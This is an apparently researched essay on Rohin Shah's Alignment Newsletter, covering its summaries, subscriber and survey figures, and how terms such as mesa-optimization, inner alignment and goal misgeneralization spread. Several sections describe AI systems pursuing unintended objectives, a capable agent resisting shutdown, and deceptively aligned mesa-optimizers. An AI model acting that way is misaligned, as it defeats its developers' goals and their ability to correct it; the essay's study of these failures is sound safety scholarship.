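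D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, in which the training data lead every run to the same fault. In a study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that did as well as possible on those data would have to use it. With underspecification, runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, produce models with different faults.

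Shah left out the ink and the explicit contrast but kept the resulting prediction that, if underspecification is the cause, performance under new conditions should be more variable as well as worse. He also left out the electronic health records, the genomics, the findings on fairness, and the recommendation that developers test directly for the behaviour they need.

In his opinion on the paper, he connected it to alignment. He sees the worry about inner alignment, that a system may do well in training while pursuing something other than its intended goal, as mainly a worry about underspecification. When the intended goal and a wrong one lead to identical behaviour on the training data, nothing in training favours the right one. For forum readers this link was the most valuable part of the entry, because it showed them that a team mostly from Google was studying, in image classifiers and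 medical models, a problem that many of them knew only as a thought experiment.

He was less impressed by the experiments. He reported that changing the seed moved image classifiers' accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.001 on ordinary test images and 0.002 to 0.024 on artificially corrupted ones. He thought even 0.024, an outlier, was not huge. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, from Google Research, reports that small changes produced "substantial variation" in every domain tested. The two judgments use different baselines. A standard deviation of 0.024 means that two runs would typically differ by two to three percentage points, which is modest beside the accuracy that classifiers lose on corrupted images anyway, but 24 times the variation on ordinary test images. For the argument about alignment, the size of the variation matters less than the fact that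 the usual test misses it.

### Whether both directions got the same effort

Shah's summaries of papers and forum posts differed, but not simply in length. Across the four issues, the forum series on Cartesian frames got the most patient explanation, at about 3,000 words, and the forum post *Alignment as Translation* got the thinnest summary, at about 170. The paper on underspecification got about 300 words. The lead entry on double descent got nearly 400, along with an opinion almost as long and three related entries further down.

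The entries differ more clearly in the reasons they give readers to care. Hubinger's post in issue 77 and the remark about inner alignment in issue 134 gave forum readers a reason to take an interest in the two academic results. The forum ideas came with no comparable reason for machine-learning researchers. Shah judged *Alignment as Translation* by whether it identified the main source of AI risk, and Cartesian frames by whether they settled a question that people in AI safety had been discussing. Shah was an excellent guide to machine learning for readers who already shared these forum questions. Other readers would have learned what forum authors thought, clearly explained, but could reasonably have concluded that it had little to do with their own work.

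Double descent is an experimental finding that anybody who works with neural networks can use. Garrabrant was offering a way of thinking, as he said himself, and Shah could hardly report an application that did not exist yet. The complaint is stronger against the entry on *Alignment as Translation*, because Wentworth had written the relevant paragraphs, about examples and rewards, and Shah cut them.

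Readers from both sides needed some background knowledge. To follow the forum entries, they had to know already why a goal-directed system would resist an off switch, though the issue on Cartesian frames opened with a reminder of the embedded agency posts and a link to the earlier summary. The machine-learning entries often required more. In issue 94 a contributor, Zach, summarized a paper on training agents by imitation in terms of MDPs, GAIL and a Wasserstein critic, and listed another paper as a prerequisite. Few forum readers without a machine-learning background could have read his entry from beginning to end, whereas an academic with no forum background could have read the whole issue on Cartesian frames.

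These texts show only what Shah and his contributors sent. They don't show whether a machine-learning researcher read all 3,000 words about Alice and Bob in issue 127 or stopped at the word "Cartesian". Issues 94, 127 and 134 have no comments on LessWrong. Under issue 77, one reader wrote that he did not understand Shah's objection to a proposed explanation of double descent, and suggested what it might mean. Shah confirmed that his guess was right.

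## What subscriber figures, comments and surveys show about its readers

Shah published statistics for his mailing list in April 2019 and April 2021, and asked readers each time to fill in a short survey. The statistics show how many people subscribed, opened an issue or clicked on a link. It is harder to find out who these people were, which matters more for judging whether the newsletter connected academics with forum readers.

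### How the list grew

Shah reported in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that the list had 889 subscribers on 5 April 2019. Two years later it had 2,443. By December 2021 it had passed 2,600, and the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the newsletter gave the same figure in March and May 2022. Whoever updated the entry may have changed only the date, so the size of the list when the newsletter stopped is uncertain.

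In an ordinary week of the first year, the list grew by up to 25 people. It grew by more in seven weeks:

| Between issues | Subscribers | Gain | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 to 141 | 139 | the initial announcement |
| 3 and 4 | 148 to 238 | 90 | probably still the announcement |
| 14 and 15 | 328 to 405 | 77 | none that he could remember |
| 16 and 17 | 412 to 524 | 112 | a tweet by Miles Brundage |
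| 17 and 18 | 524 to 553 | 29 | a post on Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's promotion of issue 13 |
| 18 and 19 | 553 to 590 | 37 | the after-effects of the previous two weeks |
| 30 and 31 | 653 to 689 | 36 | a blog post by Rosie Campbell |

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, and Campbell had each recommended their favourite newsletters. Many LessWrong readers followed the blog Slate Star Codex. LessWrong's moderators also "curated" issue 13, selecting it for all readers to see. The issue has 70 points on Shah's list, while none of the previous twelve got more than 16.

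In these seven weeks the list gained 520 subscribers, nearly 60 per cent of the 887 it gained in its first year. The causes Shah could name were mostly people in or near AI safety recommending the newsletter to their own followers. He did not mention any conference, university mailing list or academic blog. Of the causes he named, Brundage's tweet is the most likely to have reached machine learning academics, since many of them used Twitter.

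After the initial announcement, Shah did nothing to publicize the newsletter, and it kept growing by word of mouth. In its first year, the list gained about eight people a week outside the seven big weeks. It gained about 15 a week between April 2019 and April 2021, and between four and eight a week for the rest of 2021.

### Opens and clicks

Shah gave the share of subscribers who opened a typical issue and the share who clicked on a link in it. Multiplying these by the number of subscribers gives a rough head count:

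| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

Opens are a rough measure of readership. Mailing services usually record one when the reader's email program loads a tiny hidden image, so they miss people whose programs block images and count people who close the email at once. Early in the pandemic, the newsletter's open rate alternated between under 20 per cent and over 40 per cent and was never in between, and Shah did not know why. The measurement was probably faulty, since hundreds of readers are unlikely to have lost and regained interest together every other week.

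In 2019 he guessed that the rates were falling because the most interested people had subscribed first, so later subscribers brought the average down. He thought some people might also have grown bored and stopped opening the emails without unsubscribing. By 2021 he gave more weight to boredom, which he called natural attrition. He also suspected that new subscribers open more emails than old ones. If so, a publicity campaign would have raised the rate, but he had never run one.

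The fall in the open rate is not a major concern, because the list gained 1,554 subscribers in those two years and about 500 opens per issue. If the original subscribers kept opening issues at the same rate, about a third of the new ones opened each issue. Shah said he was not too worried, noting that the number of opens had gone way up.

Clicks did not rise, although the subscriber list had nearly tripled. Shah suggested that his summaries now taught more, so readers had less need to open the originals, and that he covered fewer items, so readers were less likely to find one that interested them. Both reasons fit his move from advertising the originals to explaining them, and flat clicks are consistent with the new summaries working.

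Clicks are the most direct evidence available of exchange between the two literatures. An academic who clicks on a forum post, or a forum reader who clicks on a paper, has at least looked at the other side's work in its original form. About 100 people per issue clicked on something in both 2019 and 2021. Some of them may have clicked only on a job advertisement or a paper from their own field, so the number who crossed over was probably smaller. The other 850 or so who opened an issue in 2021 knew the articles only through Shah's account of them, if they read it.

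### Readers outside the mailing list

Shah gave no figures for the people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter without subscribing.

By April 2019 the newsletter was also available in Mandarin, after Xiaohu Zhu offered to translate it. Shah copied the translations to the newsletter's main web page and hoped it would spread among AI researchers in China. This was the one part of the project aimed directly at researchers who were unlikely to be on LessWrong, but there seem to be no public figures on how many of them read it. Zhu kept the translation going for some time and later told a forum reader that he had synchronised it with the English edition.

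Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, also read the newsletter aloud for an audio edition. In *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast, he called it "just an audio version of a newsletter". A site that collects podcast data counts 100 episodes in the feed, but such a round number may be the most the feed displays. The site's list of recent episodes goes from issue 163, in September 2021, to issue 172, in July 2022, so Miles may have skipped the eight issues in between.

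The same site lists the podcast at number 45 on Apple's British technology-news chart on 16 February 2026, more than three years after the last episode, and at number 86 two days later. A podcast may need very few listeners to rank that low on such a narrow chart, and there is no public count of its audience.

### Who subscribed

Most of the 889 subscribers cannot have been the safety researchers Shah was writing for, because he estimated that there were only 100 to 200 of them.

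He guessed that the others might be people with an intellectual interest in AI safety who did not work on it, researchers on fairness, bias and AI ethics (a few of whom had told him they were interested in the newsletter), or non-technical researchers who wanted a sense of what AI could do. He still didn't see how such people could follow it. Perhaps it was easier than he thought, or they ignored the summaries and used it as a list of papers. Perhaps they only had the illusion of understanding it, or liked feeling part of an elite that understood the jargon. He found only the first explanation plausible. The click rate also counts against the second, because people who wanted only links would click on them, and in 2019 at least 70 per cent of those who opened an issue did not.

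A reader on LessWrong offered another explanation for the number of subscribers. About 2,500 people answered the annual survey of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and the reader guessed that the whole movement was about four times that size. About 16 per cent of respondents called AI risk a top priority, which would mean about 2,000 people across the movement, after some generous rounding. If half of them were considering a career in the field, that would make 1,000, close to the newsletter's total. Shah thought this roughly plausible, but he would have estimated that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. If the reader was right, the newsletter could have reached its total without any academics from outside these circles.

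Shah also looked up a random sample of 25 subscribers, which is better evidence. He had met eight and heard of two more. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Two were AI researchers sympathetic to that concern, three were students, three were people interested in AI and existential risk, and two were involved with AI startups. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk. He could not easily find the remaining five. He wrote that it was very hard to work out why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed.

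The six researchers are the main evidence that the newsletter reached academics outside the safety community. They make up 24 per cent of the sample of 25, which would be about 213 of the 889 subscribers. But the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 11 to 43 per cent, or roughly 100 to 390 subscribers.

Even 100 would be a respectable number, since it equals the low end of Shah's estimate for the whole safety field. But the labels are a bigger problem than the sampling error. Shah labelled these six only as researchers, without specifying that they worked on AI or at a university, although he called the two sympathetic ones "AI researchers". The six may also have been interested in existential risk without showing it publicly. Critch had described how hard it was to raise the subject before 2018, and some researchers may have preferred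 to follow it quietly by email. The five people Shah could not find may or may not have included more researchers.

Subscribers don't necessarily read the newsletter, either. At the average open rate, three of the six would have opened a given issue, and probably fewer than one would have clicked on anything. So the sample supports only the claim that by 2019 a substantial number of researchers outside the safety community had signed up. Shah did not repeat the sampling in 2021, when the list had grown by 1,554 people, about whom even less is known.

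### What readers wrote back

Very few readers responded in public. In April 2019 Shah said he got a comment on the newsletter's content perhaps once every three or four weeks, not counting one person at CHAI whom he talked to often. This puzzled him because the newsletter was on sites where people comment often.

The totals on LessWrong confirm his impression. Excluding the two unnumbered retrospectives, 81 of the 173 issues had no comments as of November 2025, and the median issue had one. The issues had 525 comments in total, including Shah's own replies, and 95 of those were on issue 80. Issues without comments were most common in the first year, when 34 of the first 52 got none. Comments increased for a while after Shah asked for feedback in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, and issues 55 to 64 each got at least two.

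Shah considered several reasons for the lack of comments. People might be treating the newsletter as a reading list, which would give them little to comment on. They might agree with him, in which case he wondered whether he was accomplishing anything. He thought the most likely explanation was that he told people things they had not known but accepted immediately, and he suspected that people do not learn much that way.

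One reader suggested to Shah that the newsletter drew few comments because most people got it by email and would never see a comment on LessWrong, while the people on LessWrong might not care about the particular paper. Shah also avoided strong criticism, so readers seldom felt a need to correct him. If this is right, the lack of comments on an issue is weak evidence that nobody read it.

The retrospective got 31 comments, and several people explained what they used the newsletter for. One said that without it they would not know how to find all the new papers and posts. Another, who described himself as a layman building infrastructure for technical people, read it now and then to follow general trends. A third was not seriously involved in AI research and did not understand most of the newsletter in detail. They wanted to keep an eye on the field in case they joined it in a few years, and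 planned to go back through the archives if they did.

A second-year college student who hoped to work on computing ethics looked up whatever the summaries left unexplained. The student laughed at Shah's theory about wanting to feel part of an elite and said, "that might be me at this point!"

The newsletter reached forum readers who would otherwise have seen little academic research. One reader called it "a pretty prominent clearinghouse for academic AI alignment research updates" and would not have been surprised if many subscribers got most of their news about that research from it. Shah agreed that it strongly affected what AI safety researchers heard about, and said its effect on everybody else was much weaker.

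None of the people who described themselves in these discussions was a machine-learning academic who had discovered forum research through the newsletter, though that could be because such people do not comment on LessWrong. When someone wondered whether LessWrong attracted the casual readers and email the serious ones, Shah replied that plenty of email subscribers skimmed too. He added that skimmers probably far outnumbered careful readers, so hearing from a few skimmers was little evidence that careful readers did not exist. The second retrospective, from 2021, has no comments on LessWrong.

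### The benefits Shah hoped for

In 2019 Shah listed five ways in which the newsletter might be useful, and he was more confident about some than others.

The first benefit, that technical researchers would learn about areas outside their own subfield, was the one he cared about most and was least sure of. The second was that newcomers could build up knowledge without a mentor. He had not expected this to amount to much when he started, but a year later he was less sure of that. The college student and the reader who planned to go through the archives are at least examples of this benefit.

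The next two effects were on reputation, and he was fairly confident that they were positive. He thought the newsletter improved the standing of AI safety among AI researchers generally, because it mixed competent discussion of current systems with speculation about future ones, which showed that he was not "some random outsider critiquing AI researchers". It also gave people a reason to listen to him and to CHAI. He had not foreseen either effect because he had not expected so many subscribers, and he said neither would have justified the time he spent on the newsletter. Finally, he thought it might be of some value to subscribers who did not work on long-term safety, strategy or policy, but he knew so little about this that he counted that value as zero.

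His confidence about reputation is hard to check because it depends on machine-learning researchers having read the newsletter and thought better of the field because of it, and he cited no researcher who had. People in the safety field regularly thanked him, so he concluded that the newsletter must be worth something to them, though he did not have a good model of why they valued it. His best guess was that the value was large, but he saw a real chance that he would reverse that judgement if he knew more.

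### The surveys

Shah surveyed readers in 2019 and 2021 to learn more about them, but he does not appear to have published the results of either survey. The 2019 survey took three minutes, and he described himself as badgering people to answer it. The compulsory questions in the 2021 survey took two minutes. He was still no surer of the newsletter's impact in 2021, so the first survey can't have told him much about it.

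The only published survey results come from someone other than Shah. On 30 June 2022 an anonymous LessWrong post, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources*, asked people who worked on alignment or were interested in it to rate the materials they had used. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, helped with the survey, and Shah advertised it in issue 172. The host of AXRP, an interview podcast about research on AI risk, ran the survey. AXRP was one of the items, so the host stayed anonymous to keep people from adjusting their answers.

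Respondents saw a list of 24 books, courses, podcasts, newsletters and other resources and ticked those they had spent more than 30 minutes on. They rated each of these from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). They also gave the probability that they would recommend it to a friend entering the field and to a paid alignment researcher. There were 139 entries with information about the respondent, but only 99 with usable ratings, partly because going back to change an answer corrupted the data. The host then calculated an average rating for each resource and a total, which is the average multiplied by the number of people who used it. The newsletter's scores were as follows:

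| Respondents | Total usefulness | Rank by total | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 117 | 5th | 2.5 or lower |
| People trying to move into technical alignment work | 76 | 2nd | 2.7 or lower |
| People spending time on technical alignment problems | 42 | 4th | 2.6 |
| People paid to do technical alignment research | 19 or lower | outside the top 5 | 3.2 |

Among all 99 people, the newsletter's total was high because many of them had used it. The total was 117 and the average was no more than 2.5, so at least about 46 people had spent half an hour with it. Only the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, talks by researchers and Miles's videos had higher totals.

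The paid researchers rated it far higher, between "very" and "extremely" useful. On average, they rated only AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers do research projects in teams, higher. They were quite likely to recommend the newsletter to their peers, at about the same rate as the *ML Safety Newsletter*, though they preferred conversations with researchers and AXRP. It was not among their top recommendations for newcomers. These responses are the best evidence that the newsletter did what Shah most wanted it to do, but they are extremely thin evidence. The average rating was 3.2 and the ratings added up to no more than 19, so at most six paid researchers rated it.

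Shah had invited his own subscribers to take the survey, so the respondents were not a random sample, and the results probably overstate how widely people in the field used the newsletter. The host later cautioned against firm conclusions, partly because of who chooses to answer such surveys, and partly because the fact that people like a resource they chose doesn't show whether others would have liked it.

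The larger limitation for studying the link between academia and the forums is whom the host set out to ask. The survey sorted people by how involved they were in alignment, and almost everyone who took it was already interested. A machine-learning professor who subscribed out of curiosity, as perhaps some of the six in Shah's sample did, would have had little reason to fill it in.

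## Whether the newsletter spread a shared vocabulary

Technical terms are easier to trace than readers because most of the relevant events have dates. If the newsletter spread a term from one group to the other, the term's first publication should at least come before Shah's explanation of it in an issue, and that explanation should come before someone else's use of the term in a paper.

Names also catch on for reasons mostly unrelated to people's preferences. In his survey talk, Shah had doubts about "value learning", the usual name for methods that teach a machine what people want, because "value" sounds like moral philosophy, while the term also covers a robot that learns to clean a room reliably. He suggested "specification learning" but kept using "value learning" because it was already established.

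### Mesa-optimization and inner alignment

Developers train a neural network with gradient descent, an optimizer that searches for a good network by changing the network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what happens if this search finds a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning one that looks through possible actions for those that best serve some goal. They coined the term mesa-optimization for this. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and the network is a mesa-optimizer, whose mesa-objective may differ from the objective that its developers trained it on. A forum reader who asked about the choice of "mesa" was told that it is Greek for "inside" and serves as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer sits one level below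 another optimizer.

In the same talk, Shah explained the idea with tic-tac-toe. Suppose someone searches through Python programs for one that plays the game well. At first the search finds programs with useful habits, such as starting in the centre or completing a row that already has two marks. Eventually it finds minimax, an algorithm that itself searches, looking ahead through possible moves to find the best one. That program's objective may differ slightly from what the person wanted, and the difference won't show as long as the game stays the same. If the program were then used to play Connect Four, it might still aim for three in a row and lose badly.

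Outer alignment, which Shah also called the specification problem, means giving the training process an objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective.

The term "mesa-optimizer" was new in June 2019, but the idea was older. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, gives "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemons" as earlier names and credits Wei Dai with a similar idea in a thread on SL4, an old mailing list. MIRI reported in its August 2019 newsletter that Ortega and colleagues had also discussed mesa-optimization that year, independently of Hubinger's team, under the heading "spontaneous meta-learning". Meta-learning is the ordinary machine-learning term for learning how to learn, so a researcher in that field could have met the idea in familiar words without ever hearing of a mesa-optimizer.

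The paper by Hubinger and colleagues is dated 11 June 2019. Shah published issue 58, "Mesa optimization: what it is, and why we should care", on 24 June. It has 55 points on LessWrong, and only two numbered issues on Shah's list there have more. Shah had argued that an outsider's opinion corrects for an author's optimism, but he was not quite an outsider here, because he had given feedback on earlier versions of the paper.

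Hubinger kept promoting the term himself. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, he proposed tests that others could run and argued that a clear demonstration could help show that inner alignment was "a real issue". A few days after Hubinger suggested building a mesa-optimizer to study, another forum author designed a small game for the purpose. An agent earns rewards by opening chests, each of which needs a key. In training, keys are rare, so an agent does very well by grabbing every key it sees, since it will usually have used its last one. In the test, keys are plentiful, and the agent would probably keep collecting them when it should be looking for chests. Shah covered this kind of work in issue 67, in early October 2019. He had also written his own proposal for demonstrating an inner alignment failure and invited others to carry it out.

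### Two kinds of robustness

A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was trained in. On 30 August 2019 Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, published a short forum note on an idea left out of their paper. A system can fail in a new situation by losing its abilities, or by keeping them and using them for the wrong purpose. The second kind worried him more, because a capable agent with the wrong goal might resist attempts to shut it down.

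Mikulik treated robustness as two quantities. He argued that developers might prefer a system that becomes completely confused in a new situation to one that stays competent and pursues the wrong objective, contrary to the usual view that more robustness is always better. He admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately.

Shah made the note the headline of issue 66, about a month later. Mikulik had loosely described his two axes as "something like" capabilities and alignment. Shah's title gave them matching names, "capability robustness" and "alignment robustness". This is the most likely case of the newsletter adding wording that others could pick up.

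Forum readers hardly needed issue 66 to learn about the split, though. Mikulik's note has 77 points on LessWrong, compared with 12 for the issue. The discussion also took place under the note, and was about whether the two kinds of failure are distinct. One reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of objective. Another suggested a classifier that misreads a picture of a panda, but if its objective is to classify pandas accurately, it seems to have failed at that too.

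A commenter who worked on robots had a better example. Some robots plan by searching for a good route, and in a hard new setting the search may find only a poor one even though the goal has not changed. He conceded that an observer can always explain clumsy behaviour as perfectly serving some strange goal. But people tell incompetence from bad intentions all the time, and he thought experiments with further training or different prompts could often make the same distinction in machines.

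In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the second kind of failure in trained agents. Issue 153 of the Alignment Newsletter, from about June of that year, describes three experiments:

- In CoinRun, a video game with obstacles, the coin that earns the reward was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it, ran to the right-hand end and jumped, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.
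- In a maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Another agent learned to go to a yellow gem and, when the choice was a yellow star or a red gem, went to the star.
- In the game of keys and chests, an agent that had trained with few keys collected too many once they were common.

The team also examined the CoinRun network with interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network responds to, and found that it responded much more strongly to the wall on the right than to the coin. Shah was glad that somebody had "finally" run such experiments. He liked CoinRun best because it showed so clearly that the agent had kept its abilities but not the objective.

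Of these histories, this one gives the strongest evidence that the newsletter spread vocabulary. The newsletter's readers had met the game of keys and chests in issue 67, and the 2021 paper contrasts the failures it studies with failures of "capability robustness", the phrase in the title of issue 66. But both the game and the distinction appeared on the forum before they appeared in the newsletter, and the experimenters were forum authors. (Issue 74 had listed a post by Langosco about policy careers in Europe.) "Capability robustness" could also have come from shortening Mikulik's "robustness in capabilities". Koch and Langosco replaced the other half of Shah's pair, "alignment robustness", with "objective robustness". Failures of objective robustness later became known as goal misgeneralization, and Shah, Varma and colleagues used that name in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), so "alignment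 robustness" did not last even in Shah's own work.

Issue 153 also shows that people were far from agreeing on what the terms meant. In the highlight, Shah wrote "objective robustness / inner alignment / mesa optimization", as though one explanation covered all three. Later in the issue, he summarized a companion post in which Koch and Langosco explained that people used "inner alignment" in two senses.

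People who take the objective-focused view worry that a capable network will internally run some kind of search guided by an explicit mesa-objective, and they want that objective to match the one the developers chose. People who take the generalization-focused view worry that a system will act competently in new situations but towards the wrong end, whatever computation it runs internally. They want good behaviour on the training data first, and then some assurance that no input will lead to a catastrophe.

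The CoinRun experiments are good evidence of inner alignment failure in the behavioural sense, because the agent runs past the coin. They provide little evidence of failure in the sense that requires a mesa-optimizer. To show that the agent is one, someone would also have to find a search and a goal inside it, and it may have only a habit of running right.

### Competence, alignment and coping with impacts

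The third case is the word "alignment". Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a diagram that divided the problem of making AI turn out well into three main parts. An AI system has to be competent, meaning that it succeeds at what it tries to do, and aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want. People also have to cope with the impacts of AI that works. In his talk, Shah gave examples of such impacts that could occur without any system intending harm: AI might make wars more destructive, or speed up change so much that a society locks in bad values.

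Researchers call the middle part intent alignment. A human assistant who misreads a timetable and books the wrong flight is aligned but incompetent, while one who books expensive flights to earn a commission is misaligned, even if he is competent.

Issue 74, *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (Shah, 20 November 2019), used Christiano's diagram as the summary, with one sentence to introduce it. Shah put all his other comments on the diagram in his opinion section, so it is unusually easy to see what the newsletter added.

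Shah began with the "alignment tax", the extra technical burden of making a system safe. He broadly agreed with Christiano that the tax applied to alignment and not to competence. He thought the main technical problem for long-term safety was to build powerful systems with the right motivation. He hoped such a system would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so it would matter less if its abilities were sometimes unreliable. Its motivation would have to be reliable, though, which might still require techniques such as adversarial training, in which an opponent looks for situations where the system behaves badly.

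Shah then sorted policy work with the same scheme. Some of it helps developers pay the tax, some helps society handle the impacts, and better coordination can do both. As an example, he said that worries about publishing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had given researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text and had led them to coordinate on when not to release a model.

Shah was less sure how widely the scheme applied. Christiano was mostly thinking about systems that learn, and Shah would not have been surprised if the scheme fit poorly with powerful systems that work by deduction.

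Issue 74 leaves out an objection that forum readers had raised to the narrow definition. One commenter agreed with most of what Shah liked about it but complained that it moved some crucial and urgent problems out of "alignment" and into "competence". Under this definition, a system that sincerely tries to help but has a badly mistaken idea of what people value would be aligned. The mistake would be just as dangerous, but alignment researchers might decide that preventing it is someone else's job.

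Intent alignment caught on fairly well on the forum. Shah had linked the idea to issue 33, from November 2018, and he used the phrase in the title of issue 81 and in his talk, where he treated it as another name for corrigibility. Ngo's case for AI risk relied on it in 2020, but it did not replace the broader definition of alignment. The threefold division caught on less. Issue 74 drew no comments, and LessWrong lists only one later post that links to it, *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, whose title suggests that its writer was interested in the tax.

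### Finite factored sets and other terms that did not travel

The newsletter devoted whole issues to Scott Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames (issue 127) and finite factored sets (issue 163). Neither term became common in machine learning.

Finite factored sets are a way of working out which of two things came first from data alone. Suppose someone records a pair of bits, one at each end of a noisy wire, without knowing which end is the sender's. Over many trials, the left and right bits come out like this:

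| | Right bit 1 | Right bit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Left bit 1 | 56% | 24% |
| Left bit 0 | 6% | 14% |

The left end is the sender's, because noise on a wire does not depend on what the sender sent, but it does affect what arrives. The bits disagree in 24 of the 80 cases where the left bit is 1 and in 6 of the 20 where it is 0, which is 30 per cent either way. They disagree about 10 per cent of the time when the right bit is 1 and about 63 per cent when it is 0, so the disagreement does depend on the right bit.

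Garrabrant's theory makes this exact by treating every possible outcome as the result of several independent choices, called factors. The history of a feature is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one feature comes before another if its history is part of the other's. The right bit and whether the two bits disagree together determine the left bit, so every factor in the left bit's history is also in the history of the right bit or of the disagreement. The left bit and the disagreement are independent, so they share no factors unless that independence is a numerical coincidence. Every factor in the left bit's history is therefore in the right bit's history too. The reverse is false because the right bit also depends on the noise.

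The standard approach to such questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who draws arrows between variables that the researcher has chosen beforehand. With only the two bits as variables, this approach shows that they are related but not the direction of the relationship. Garrabrant's method can infer more because it can also use the disagreement between the bits, which was not one of the chosen variables.

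Shah used this difference to interest machine-learning researchers. He opened issue 163, on 8 September 2021, by observing that deep learning matters largely because networks find useful features themselves, whereas existing theories of cause and effect assume the features are already given. He warned that his interpretation was freer than usual and that Garrabrant might not agree with it. The issue has 41 points on LessWrong, about twice the usual number, and no comments.

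Garrabrant's work also had plenty of publicity outside the newsletter. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of his introductory talk, came out on 23 May. He discussed the theory for at least an hour on 24 June in AXRP's podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). Two weeks after Shah's issue, he posted *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) on arXiv, where academics could find and cite it. If a careful explanation in the newsletter could by itself move a term into machine learning, this one was well placed to do so.

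Machine-learning researchers did not adopt the term "ascription universality" either, although Shah put universality in the title of issue 81 and, in his talk, called ascription universality "the term to look for". A supervisor who has this property with respect to an AI system knows everything the system knows, including how it chose its output, and so would catch the plagiarism in Shah's example of the novel.

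Mesa-optimization is an odder word than any of these, but the papers and posts about it described a failure that experimenters could look for in a trained agent. Garrabrant's and Christiano's concepts were meant for theorists, and researchers who weren't asking the same questions had little use for them. A term's usefulness to experimenters seems to have mattered more to its spread than how much space Shah gave it.

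### What the dates can show

The table puts the histories in order. The dates of issues 33, 66, 67 and 153 are estimates from the newsletter's weekly schedule.

| Term | First public use | Newsletter | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimization | Hubinger and colleagues, June 2019 | Issue 58, June 2019 | *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023 |
| Inner alignment | Hubinger and colleagues, June 2019 | Issues 58 and 67, June and October 2019 | Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021 |
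| Capability and alignment robustness | Mikulik's forum note, August 2019 | Issue 66, September 2019 | Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021, as "capability" and "objective" robustness |
| Alignment as what a system is trying to do | Christiano, 2018 | Issue 33, November 2018, and issue 74, November 2019 | Ngo, 2020 |
| Competence, alignment, coping | Christiano's diagram, 2019 | Issue 74, November 2019 | One forum post that links to the issue |
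| Finite factored sets | Garrabrant's talk, May 2021 | Issue 163, September 2021 | Garrabrant's own paper, September 2021 |

The last column lists early or prominent uses, which may not be the first. The 2023 paper on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, is the best sign that machine-learning researchers adopted one of these words. It appeared more than a year after the newsletter's last issue.

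In every row where other authors used the term, they did so after the newsletter had explained it, but also after its original publication, usually on a site they read. The newsletter came out 13 days after the paper on mesa-optimization and about a month after Mikulik's note. Anyone who used the terms two years later could have learned them from the newsletter or from the original source, so the dates don't show whether the newsletter helped spread them.

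Shah's skill as an editor makes it harder to tell whether the newsletter spread these terms. He looked for new ideas that alignment researchers would find useful, and those are the ideas most likely to spread without help. If he chose well, many of the terms in his highlights would have become common even without the newsletter.

### Where people said they had learned the terms

Shah gave the clearest account of influence. In issue 153 he wrote that he strongly preferred the generalization-focused view of inner alignment, but warned readers not to count his preference as independent support for it. He explained that Koch and Langosco's description of the view had come from his presentations, comments and conversations with them, but he did not mention the newsletter.

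Something similar had happened before. A forum author had suggested replacing talk of mesa-optimizers with talk of "malign generalization", meaning cases where a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. Shah agreed strongly in the opinion he drafted for the newsletter, because he thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. He added that the author had written the post right after talking to him. Both times he influenced how people talked about the subject through conversations in person, before the newsletter covered it. Despite his endorsement, "malign generalization" did not become the standard name.

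Even people close to the discussion could lose track of Shah's position. One forum author remarked that neither he nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, which surprised a reader who had just read a comment by Shah that seemed to predict them.

Kirchner and colleagues used the newsletter as a source of articles, which tells us nothing about where they got their terms.

Writers who explained mesa-optimization to a wider public directed readers to sources other than the newsletter. The Effective Altruism Forum's introduction, *Mesa-Optimization*, recommends Robert Miles's video as excellent and complains that the existing written descriptions were not simple enough for a broad audience, although Issue 58 of the newsletter had been public since 2019. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a blog post explaining a joke about the subject to general readers,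 names the paper by Hubinger and colleagues as its main source. Both posts keep the paper's hyphen, while Shah's titles and headings have "mesa optimization" without one. This is weak evidence that the posts drew on the paper rather than the newsletter.

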